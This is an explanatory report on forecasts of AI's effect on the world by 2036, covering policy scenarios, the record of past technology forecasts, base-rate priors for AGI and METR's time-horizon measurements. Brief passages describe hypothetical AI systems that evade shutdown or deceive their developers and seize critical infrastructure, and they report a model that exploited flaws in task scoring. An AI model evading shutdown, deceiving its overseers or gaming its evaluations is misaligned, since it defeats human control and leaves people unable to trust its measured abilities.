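# Could AI transform the world within ten years? Scenarios from drone warfare to economic collapse, and how confident forecasts should be

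## What people expect of AI by 2036, and what would count as transformative

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people use their minds for, such as writing, programming or recognising what a photograph shows. Most of the current debate concerns large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text. They can answer questions and write code, and when developers set them up as "agents", they can carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. They became widely known in late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT.

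People who follow AI disagree about how it will have changed the world by the end of 2036. Some expect economic output to grow faster than it ever has. Others foresee mass unemployment among office workers, a crash in the investments that pay for data centres, or wars in which drones pick their own targets. Many AI researchers worry about systems that escape human control or help criminals and hostile states. Still others expect a large but familiar kind of change, spread over decades as it was with electricity. Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some arises because people use the same words for different things, which is easier to clear up.

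### Transformative AI and AGI

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever kind of machine it is. The term goes back to Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose 2016 definition also used the agricultural revolution as a comparison. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace the term in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of the review, and the authors checked it. Forecasters often turn the definition into a number, such as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth.

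Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI's charter uses similar words, which leave open which work counts and how much of it is "most". Sarma and colleagues list several rival definitions, including a stricter one that requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead score systems on ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 reached 57%.

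A forecast date for AGI means little without its definition, because the wording can move the date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND review cites, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", although the two sound much the same to a layperson.

### Capability, adoption and effect

Sarma and colleagues also separate three stages that forecasters often conflate. Capability is what a system can do, and this stage begins when the first system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Adoption is how widely people use that ability in everyday products and work routines. Effect is what that use changes, and this stage begins when productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states shift measurably.

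If a laboratory has a system in 2030 that closes a company's books as well as a trained accountant, the claim that AI does the work of accountants is true as a statement about capability. It is still false as a statement about adoption if most firms have not connected the system to their records, or if nobody has settled who is liable for its mistakes. Even if most firms use the system a few years later, accountants may keep their jobs because their employers ask them to do more with it. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

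How long the gaps last is disputed. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector took another two to four decades to respond, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. These facts conflict less than they seem to, because opening an account is an early step in adoption, while the factory figure measures the wait between adoption and effect. Sarma and colleagues add that the gaps may be shorter than in the past because a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment.

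### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast gives a probability or a date for a defined event, so people can later check how good it was. A scenario is a coherent story of how things could go, usually without a stated probability.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a good example. The office, which advises the British government, wrote the document so that departments could test their policies against several different futures. Its staff chose six uncertainties that they judged both important and hard to predict:

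- capability, meaning how fast AI improves;
- distribution, meaning how many companies and countries have the best systems and who can afford them;
- security, meaning whether AI stays under control and how well attackers can exploit it;
- adoption;
- labour displacement, meaning whether AI replaces workers or assists them; and
- global cooperation.

They then scored five futures from 1 to 5 on each. The table's last column gives the result for growth and jobs, mainly in Britain.

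| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation | Growth and jobs by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Minimal extra growth; job losses mostly in junior and routine roles |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Modest extra growth; significant layoffs in exposed sectors |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Growth back at early-2000s rates; unemployment stable |
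| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Weak demand cancels most of the extra growth; unemployment as in a recession |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Growth as in the post-war boom; unemployment above recession levels |

A score of 1 for capability still means systems well beyond those of 2026. Futures with the same capability can differ widely. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both have AI that can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and companies use AI mainly to produce more. In Transformation Economy, companies automate the jobs, only half of the displaced workers find new ones, and the fall in their spending cancels nearly all the growth the technology should have brought.

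The office gives no likelihoods, and its method could not have produced any. For the first edition, built in 2023, the team combined the extremes of five uncertainties into 32 possible futures and removed the incoherent ones. Experts then voted on the remaining 13 and kept the five they found most diverse and informative. This is a sensible way to choose test cases, but it does not make the five futures equally likely or the middle one the best guess. The 2026 edition follows the same approach. It also leaves out any response by the British government so that officials can try out their own, which means some of the harm in these futures occurs because nobody in the scenarios acts to prevent it.

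### Other views of the decade

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published a comparable set a year earlier. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) sorts five futures by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. In Plateau, AI runs into technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. In Big AI, a few companies sell capable agents and come to dominate the market. Arms Race centres on rivalry between the United States and China. In Diplomacy, a major AI incident slows development. In Take-off, AI automates AI research and goes on to exceed human abilities. Each future has two endings.

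Counting the scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* is not a sound way to estimate odds, because of how the think tank's team chose them. The team reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations, and then discarded those that they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, because they thought that misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because they thought such futures unlikely. Disasters are thus more frequent in the set than they would be in a random draw of plausible futures. The team considered adding likelihoods and decided against it. Even so, *The future of AI* forecasts, as one of its main conclusions, that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", on the ground that existing systems are already enough to change work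 and culture. It gives no number for this forecast and no way to test it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, hold close to the opposite view. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, which shares its title with their 2025 essay, they argue that a long causal chain connects gains in capability to changes in society. Benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, and deployment is slow because firms must redesign their work and legislators must change rules. In a set of slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path into four steps: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. A language model is a method and an AI code editor is a product, and testing the model does not show whether the product is useful.

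Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but compare it to electricity and expect it to have profound effects. They expect these effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. In the British scenarios, slow adoption appears only alongside slow progress, though the Government Office for Science acknowledges in its list of limitations that high capability could coexist with low adoption if legal, organisational or cultural barriers persist.

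The normal-technology position is hard to test. Its proponents call their thesis almost tautological, and "as much a prescription as a prediction". When the team behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress towards superhuman AI, asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would look much like 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045 in the same way. Their claim that economic effects will come slowly can be checked, since a large jump in output or unemployment before 2036 would count heavily against it.

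Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, apply the argument about slow adoption to jobs, but accept that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adapt. They argue separately that society can strengthen its defences against misuse in time.

### Outcomes that can be checked at the end of 2036

People could argue indefinitely about whether AI has "transformed the world", so the table lists outcomes that they could check against data up to the end of 2036.

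| Outcome | Threshold | What makes it hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth | World output, after inflation, grows by 30% or more in at least one calendar year | Statistics handle new and free products badly |
| Mass unemployment | For a full year, US unemployment is at least 5 percentage points higher than it would have been without AI | An ordinary recession also raises unemployment |
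| Investment bust, or depression | Bust: yearly capital spending by the largest AI investors falls by half within two years of its peak. Depression: US or world output falls 10% below its peak | A bust can pass without a depression, and a depression can have other causes |
| War dominated by autonomous weapons | In a major war, weapons that select and attack targets after launch without a further human decision cause most of the deaths over a full year | Outsiders can rarely tell whether a person chose the target |
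| Severe harm from AI out of control or misused | One event or campaign, with AI as a main cause, kills more than 1 million people or does more than $100 billion of damage | Investigators may disagree on how much AI contributed |
| Change within historical bounds | No explosive growth, mass unemployment, war dominated by autonomous weapons or severe harm as defined above, and average world growth over the ten years no higher than in the fastest decade since 1950 | A bust or a depression may still occur |

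The figures for unemployment and severe harm come from the Centre for Future Generations, which used them to define job loss and large-scale misuse. The Centre did not specify a currency for the damage, so the table's use of US dollars is an assumption. The table also applies the harm figures to AI systems that escape control, which the Centre did not do. The remaining thresholds are working definitions. Changing them would change the probabilities, so they need to stay fixed as evidence comes in.

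The 30% growth threshold matches the idea of a tenfold acceleration, since world output has recently grown by about 3% a year. At 3%, output doubles in roughly 23 years, and at 30% in less than three. None of the five British scenarios comes near 30% growth by 2030. Growth in Take-Off matches that of the post-war boom, and the office raises the possibility of unprecedented levels only in its outlook to 2040.

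The death threshold for severe harm is much higher than the financial one. A million deaths would be among the worst disasters of the century, whereas $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, and a bad enough cyberattack could cost that much. If AI reaches either threshold, it will probably reach the financial one first.

An economy can also cross a threshold without being transformed. American unemployment was below 5% in May 2026, so a rise of 5 points would bring it to about 10%. That would be terrible for the people affected, but it happens in deep recessions, and a single year of it would not compare with the industrial revolution. An economy that grew by 10% a year would never reach the 30% threshold, but it would double in about seven years, and most people would call that transformative.

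### Which outcomes go together

Explosive growth and mass unemployment can happen together. In the Take-Off scenario, the owners of capital grow rich, and their investment and luxury spending keep the economy growing while millions are out of work. In the Transformation Economy scenario, similar job losses reduce growth. The difference is who receives the income from AI and whether they spend it at home. The Government Office for Science describes much of that income flowing abroad in Transformation Economy. If falling wages reduced demand enough, unemployment and a financial crisis could make each other worse, as the research firm Citrini described in a widely read 2026 memo.

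A bust would make explosive growth less likely, at least for a time. The Centre for Future Generations reasons that a global recession would make it harder for AI companies to raise money, and so make automated AI research less likely this decade. But both a bust and explosive growth could happen within ten years, in either order. A bust could also be fairly mild. In the Slow Burn scenario, a market correction in 2028 bankrupts many start-ups and slows British growth without causing a recession.

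War can slow economic growth while expanding military uses of AI. A Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan would cut off many of the most advanced AI chips and, in the think tank's analysis, could set off a global economic crisis while intensifying the US-China arms race. In the British scenario Take-Off, where states fail to cooperate, countries develop drone swarms that fight without human intervention. In Augmented Growth, another of the British scenarios, shared rules keep people involved in most military uses.

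Severe harm does not depend on fast progress. Open Frontier has the lowest capability score, yet it includes weeks-long automated cyberattacks and AI systems that evade shutdown, because powerful models are freely available and defences lag behind. One of Plateau's two endings is similar. Only Take-Off, the scenario with the highest capability, includes a system that deceives its developers and gains control of critical infrastructure.

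Change within historical bounds excludes most of the other outcomes by definition, but it is compatible with a bust, since investors have lost fortunes on new technology before. The other rows overlap so much that a forecaster's probabilities for them can add up to more than 100%. For example, a world like Take-Off in the 2030s might count towards explosive growth, mass unemployment and severe harm at once.

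## How past forecasts of new technology turned out

Several researchers have graded old technology forecasts. The share they judged right ranges from 14% to almost 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each study counted as right.

### What the grading studies found

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale. The top two grades were for forecasts that had come true, and about 45 of the 100 counted as right because their average rating reached that level. Business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best rated, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

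About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computing already had a long record of rising capability and falling cost by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap. Ten senior US Army scientists graded 81 statements about military technology in 2020, taken from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection 0.65. Most graders, for example, gave full marks to the forecast that a robotic ground vehicle would be used as a scout.

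These scores are high partly because the scoring was lenient. A forecast counted as fully right if a working system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use somewhere in the world, even as an experiment. A forecast could therefore be scored as fully right even if no army used the system widely. Kott and Perconti also dropped vague statements and turned conditional ones ("if research makes enough progress") into unconditional predictions. They did not count technologies that the forecasters failed to foresee, which they call perhaps the most serious limitation of their study.

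Forecasters do worse when they also have to get the date right. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened close to the predicted year. The allowed error was 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years off in either direction. As Kott and Perconti report the results, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead met this standard, compared with 14% of longer ones. Events came early about as often as late. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

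Carie Mullins, who worked on that study, later applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, drew them from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could check 435. Accuracy barely changed with the length of the forecast:

| Length of forecast | Right | Checked | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 | 47 | 34% |
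| 11–20 years | 42 | 128 | 33% |
| More than 20 years | 94 | 260 | 36% |

This result conflicts with the drop to 14% in the earlier study. The samples differ in forecast length and also in subject, since Mullins included population, energy and the economy. The rule also allows a 30-year forecast an 18-year window, which makes long forecasts easier to get right. Together, the two studies therefore do not establish how fast accuracy falls as forecasts get longer.

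Two of Mullins's other comparisons are relevant to AI. Economic forecasts did worst, with 17 of 91 right, and several outcomes people fear or hope for from AI are economic. Forecasts that extended a measured trend were right 48% of the time, against 16% for those that relied on expert opinion. But nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so that comparison is weak evidence about experts in general.

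Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every method beat guessing, even though expert opinion scored below 21%. The conclusion does not follow, because the statistical test could only show that a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show that is not evidence that the method was better.

Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, instead used sales to judge the "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had picked over the years. Only four had reached yearly sales above $10 billion. Eight technologies that the magazine had not picked had also passed that mark, and three of those had sales above $100 billion. A list of forecasts can therefore include many technologies that work and still miss most of those that become big businesses.

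### Why hit rates are hard to learn from

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, commissioned Mullins's study but advised against drawing major conclusions from it. His reasons, which he gives in a review of what old forecasts can teach, apply to most of this literature.

Many forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Graders have to decide whether a chess computer, or anything else built before 2000, fits that description, and a generous grader will report a higher hit rate. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody collected the right statistics.

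Few forecasters gave probabilities, which are needed to judge whether they were overconfident. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if she claimed 50% confidence but badly overconfident if she claimed 90%. Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception, because they wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of their 100 estimates. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) writes that the most natural reading is that they expected at least 90 of the innovations to arrive. Their book supports this reading, because they called a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range is 17% to 83%, so they must have given the first 100 more than 83%. About 45 of those 100 came true, which makes them grossly overconfident. Muehlhauser allows that they may have meant something weaker,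 but they were overconfident on that reading too.

There is usually no baseline for judging the forecasts' accuracy either. Kott and Perconti cite a 1981 exercise in which forecasters predicted whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would occur. The forecasters got 13 right, while coin tosses would have got about nine right. Other sets may consist mostly of easy forecasts, but nobody can tell without a contemporary poll or a simple trend line to compare them with.

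Selective examples also make the record of past forecasts hard to judge. Muehlhauser observes that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list old predictions that look prescient, while writers who doubt it list embarrassing ones. Either list can be accurate but unrepresentative. The forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since most had no plan to check their predictions later.

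The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these faults by asking experts for probabilities on precise political and economic questions with fixed answers. But when he published in 2005, few of his ten-year questions had come due, and most of his "long-term" results covered three to five years. Accuracy fell towards chance over that span, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected from how people cite the finding. In Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, most questions closed within six months. About a year ahead, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance on one measure, while the best performers, known as superforecasters, still did much better. Neither project shows how well anyone can forecast a new technology ten years ahead.

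### Does hype follow a regular cycle?

Many people answer doubts about AI by pointing to the "hype cycle", a curve from Gartner, an American research and consulting firm. Expectations rise to a peak as an invention attracts attention, then fall into what Gartner calls the trough of disillusionment, before the technology recovers and comes into ordinary use. Gartner publishes yearly charts that place new technologies on this curve. It offers them as a view of how a technology will develop over time, so they amount to forecasts.

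In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the cycle in Gartner's own databases and found that the firm's reports did not fit it consistently. They suggest that researchers could keep the idea of peaks, disappointments and recoveries without this particular model.

The investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of hype cycle charts for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The first chart, from 1995, showed speech recognition as nearly mature, but it took decades longer. "Emergent computing", on the same chart, disappeared from view. His firm, Icon Ventures, sums up his verdict on the predictions as "Not that well". Among his lessons, according to the networking blog ipSpace.net, are that the charts missed major technologies even as these became mainstream, and that many other technologies died.

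In 2024 The Economist's *Free exchange* column extended Mullany's work with its own figures. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement to despair to wide use. Many spread without any slump. Of those that slumped, about six in ten never recovered.

The curve looks more reliable than it is because failed technologies are left off later charts. The writer David Gerard points out that some technologies vanish from later editions of Gartner's charts and are replaced by others. Smartphones first appeared in 2006, already on the slope of recovery, without ever having appeared at the peak. A reader who sees only the technologies that survived will think that disappointment usually comes before success. People who remember the dotcom crash make the same mistake when they treat any slump in AI as proof that it will recover and succeed as the internet did.

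People can also make the opposite mistake, remembering failed forecasts because they make good stories and forgetting successful ones because the technology has become ordinary. *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, a 2019 article in Issues in Science and Technology, describes one failure. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation forecast a nanotechnology market worth $1 trillion by 2015, but sales of the most publicised materials, graphene and carbon nanotubes, were still far below $5 billion. These materials are only part of nanotechnology, so the comparison exaggerates the miss. The article also treated electric cars as overhyped. By 2024 about one in five new cars sold worldwide was electric or a plug-in hybrid, and few people now recall the doubts.

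After the first boom in chatbots, Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* placed generative AI, which produces text and images, just past the peak and entering the trough. According to The Economist's figures, most technologies in that position never recover. But many of the technologies on the charts were never widely used, whereas hundreds of millions of people were already using chatbots. Gartner's placement is therefore a poor guide to whether AI will slump or, if it does, recover.

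### AI's own record before 2020

AI researchers made some of the most confident failed forecasts of the last century. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That is more than most current definitions of AGI require. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology predicted that the problem of creating AI would be largely solved within a generation.

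AI funding rose and fell with these expectations. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told a British research council that AI had achieved little of what its researchers had promised. Britain then cut its support heavily, and American military funding shrank at about the same time. Historians call this the first AI winter. Funding returned around 1980 for expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from human specialists, but firms found them costly to maintain and unreliable outside a narrow subject. A second winter followed. The market for the special computers that ran many of these systems collapsed in 1987, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large state programme to build reasoning computers, ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals. AI recovered both times, while most technologies in The Economist's count did not recover at all.

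In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and recent predictions resembled those that had already failed. The study is a good reason to distrust a date that rests only on someone's authority, but it cannot show that the later predictions were wrong. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction that had come due had failed, however good its reasoning.

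Forecasters have also expected progress to be slower than it was. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed it would take ten more years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016.

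Forecasts about driverless cars were first too pessimistic, then too optimistic. The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2004 that a left turn across oncoming traffic would be very hard to program, but in 2010 Google revealed that its test cars had covered 140,000 miles on public roads. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to have access to self-driving cars within five years. Google's sister company Waymo did not open fully driverless rides to the general public until 2020, and then only in the Phoenix area.

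These cases are anecdotes, and Muehlhauser's warning about selection applies to them, but they suggest that the kind of task matters. Progress came faster than forecast on narrow tasks with a clear score or a controlled test. The worst overestimates were about general ability, or about a product that had to work everywhere. Recent language models complicate this pattern because they are much more general than a Go program. Still, forecasters should be careful about inferring a date for AGI from rapid gains on a test.

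### A first number, from 70 years without AGI

None of this gives a probability directly. Forecasters often start from a prior, the probability they assign before looking at the specific evidence. They usually get one by choosing a reference class, a set of comparable past cases, and taking the base rate, which is how often the event happened in those cases. AGI has never been built, so its own base rate is zero, which is not a useful prior because the same method would rule out everything new.

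Laplace's rule of succession can be used to estimate the chance of an event that has not yet happened. It assumes that the event has the same unknown chance in every trial and that, before the first trial, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2).

AI became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so 2026 marks 70 years without AGI. If each year is a trial, the chance for the next year is 1/72, and the chance of failure is 71/72. The chance of ten more failures in a row is

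71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81.

The chance of AGI within ten years is what remains, 1 − 71/81, or about 12%.

The rule is weakest at the start of a field. Applied in 1956, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is more extreme than any forecast Simon wrote. Tom Davidson addressed this problem in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on what he called semi-informative priors. These use general knowledge about research and technology but leave out evidence about how close present systems are to AGI.

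Davidson allowed the chance in the first year to differ from one half. If it is 1/*m*, the chance over ten years after *n* failures becomes 10/(*m* + *n* + 9). Laplace's rule is the case *m* = 2, which again gives 10/81 after 70 failures. To choose *m*, Davidson looked at several reference classes, including how often serious research fields achieve their ambitious goals and how long mathematicians take to settle famous conjectures. His central choice for the first-year chance was about 1 in 300, with 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 as reasonable alternatives. With the same 70 failures, these give chances of 2.6%, 5.6% and 0.9% over the next ten years.

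He also questioned whether forecasters should count years. Far more people work on AI now than the handful who did in 1960, so a recent year without AGI contains many more failed attempts than an early one, and the coming decade will contain many more attempts than any before it. Suppose, for illustration, that research effort has grown by 10% a year since 1956 and continues to do so. The next ten years will then contain about 1.6 times as much research as all the years so far. If each unit of research has the same chance of success, Laplace's rule gives about a 60% chance of AGI in those ten years.

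Davidson thought it more plausible that each 1% increase in the total has the same chance, since progress usually gets harder as a field matures. Under steady growth, every year brings roughly the same number of 1% increases, and the estimate returns to about 12%. It rises above that only if growth speeds up. If increases came twice as fast in the next decade as on average in the past, the decade would count as 20 trials, and the estimate would be 1 − 71/91, or 22%.

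He also counted each 1% increase in the most computation used to develop an AI system as a trial. Developers would probably raise that figure quickly, so the coming years would contain many trials. His central estimates of the probability that AGI would be developed between 2020 and the end of 2036 were about 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted computation. Combining these with other versions gave him an estimate of about 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%.

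### The choice of reference class

Each row of the table covers the ten years from 2026 and uses the same kind of arithmetic. The rows differ only in what counts as a trial or a comparable case.

| What is counted | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|
| Years since 1956, Laplace's rule | 12% |
| Years since 1956, first-year chance of 1 in 300 | 2.6% |
| Years since 2012, when neural networks began to dominate the field, Laplace's rule | 40% |
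| Equal amounts of research, growing by 10% a year, Laplace's rule | About 60% |
| 1% increases in research, arriving at twice the past rate, Laplace's rule | 22% |
| Changes as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, two in about 10,000 years | 0.2% |

The last row is about transformative AI, and the others are about AGI. Neither the calculation of 0.2% nor that of 60% has a mistake in it, yet the second figure is 300 times the first. A better formula would not close that gap, because any event belongs to many classes with different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

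The row for equal amounts of research doesn't account for the evidence that discoveries get harder, and it has the same absurd starting point as Laplace's rule. The row for revolutions gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year in which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. Starting in 2012 makes sense if neural networks were a genuinely new approach, but it discards 56 years of failure, and choosing that date because AI has done well since then is cherry-picking. Giving these estimates less weight, a reasonable starting figure for AGI is between about 3% and 20%.

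The studies that graded past forecasts raise the same difficulty. Forecasts about AI could turn out like those about computing, which long trends made unusually reliable, or like ambitious predictions about the economy, fewer than one in five of which came true. The computing record is probably a fair guide to AI's capabilities, since AI developers also have long trends to extend. The economic record is probably a closer match for AI's effects on output, jobs and financial markets, which may lag behind its capabilities if adoption is slow, as it was with electricity.

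A prior of this kind also leaves out what AI systems in 2026 can do. Someone who knew nothing about AI since 1990 except that AGI had not arrived would reach the same 12%. Measurements of current systems can change that estimate substantially if they show more than success on narrow tests.

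## How fast AI capability is growing, and whether AI research speeds itself up

The most widely cited measure of current AI capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models.

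### How METR measures the time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the average time of the people who succeeded, or an estimate where METR has no reliable timing. Each AI system then attempts every task six times. Longer tasks usually have lower success rates, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

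p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%), and *s* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 80% when (t/h)^s equals 1/4, so a system with *s* = 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. The gap between the two horizons is wider when *s* is smaller.

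The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI takes, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours, the system always succeeded on about a third of tasks of that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

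| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

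METR (2026) published the first five values in January, before a March correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The last two are later readings. All are uncertain estimates. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about 3 to 12 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

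### From 16 hours to a working year

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Recent growth has been faster. On the larger set of tasks METR introduced in January 2026, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, the AI Futures Project, put the current doubling time at four months.

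A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long as 16 hours, so a system with a 16-hour horizon is about seven doublings away from a one-year horizon. Starting from spring 2026, seven doublings would take 28 months at a four-month doubling time, reaching a one-year horizon in summer 2028. At a seven-month doubling time, they would take 49 months, until spring 2030.

Extended to the end of 2036, the same arithmetic gives an absurd horizon of more than 2,000 working years, even at seven months per doubling. Nobody could test such a claim, and few tasks that long would qualify, because METR counts only work that people cannot easily split into independent pieces. At some point the trend must slow or the measure will stop being meaningful.

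But AI could reach a one-year horizon by the end of 2036 even if the trend slowed. That date is about 128 months from spring 2026, so seven doublings would fit even if each took 18 months, more than four times as long as Kokotajlo estimates. For a ten-year forecast, whether the present pace continues therefore matters less than how well a long horizon on METR's tasks predicts performance on other work.

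### Problems with the measure

METR has few tasks long enough to test the best systems. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its January set take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on five and estimated the rest. When METR (2026) analyzed its own assumptions, it found that correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

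Errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the length of AI time horizons more than their growth rate. LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis with this uncertainty included (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size shifts the date when AI reaches a one-year horizon by only about five months.

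Estimates of growth also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models had not changed. William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes GPT-4's early successors look more impressive than they were. It doesn't explain the rise from 1 hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, because that rise was entirely above 30 minutes.

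Cheating can change a score even more. Some models exploit flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this so often in June 2026 that its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time.

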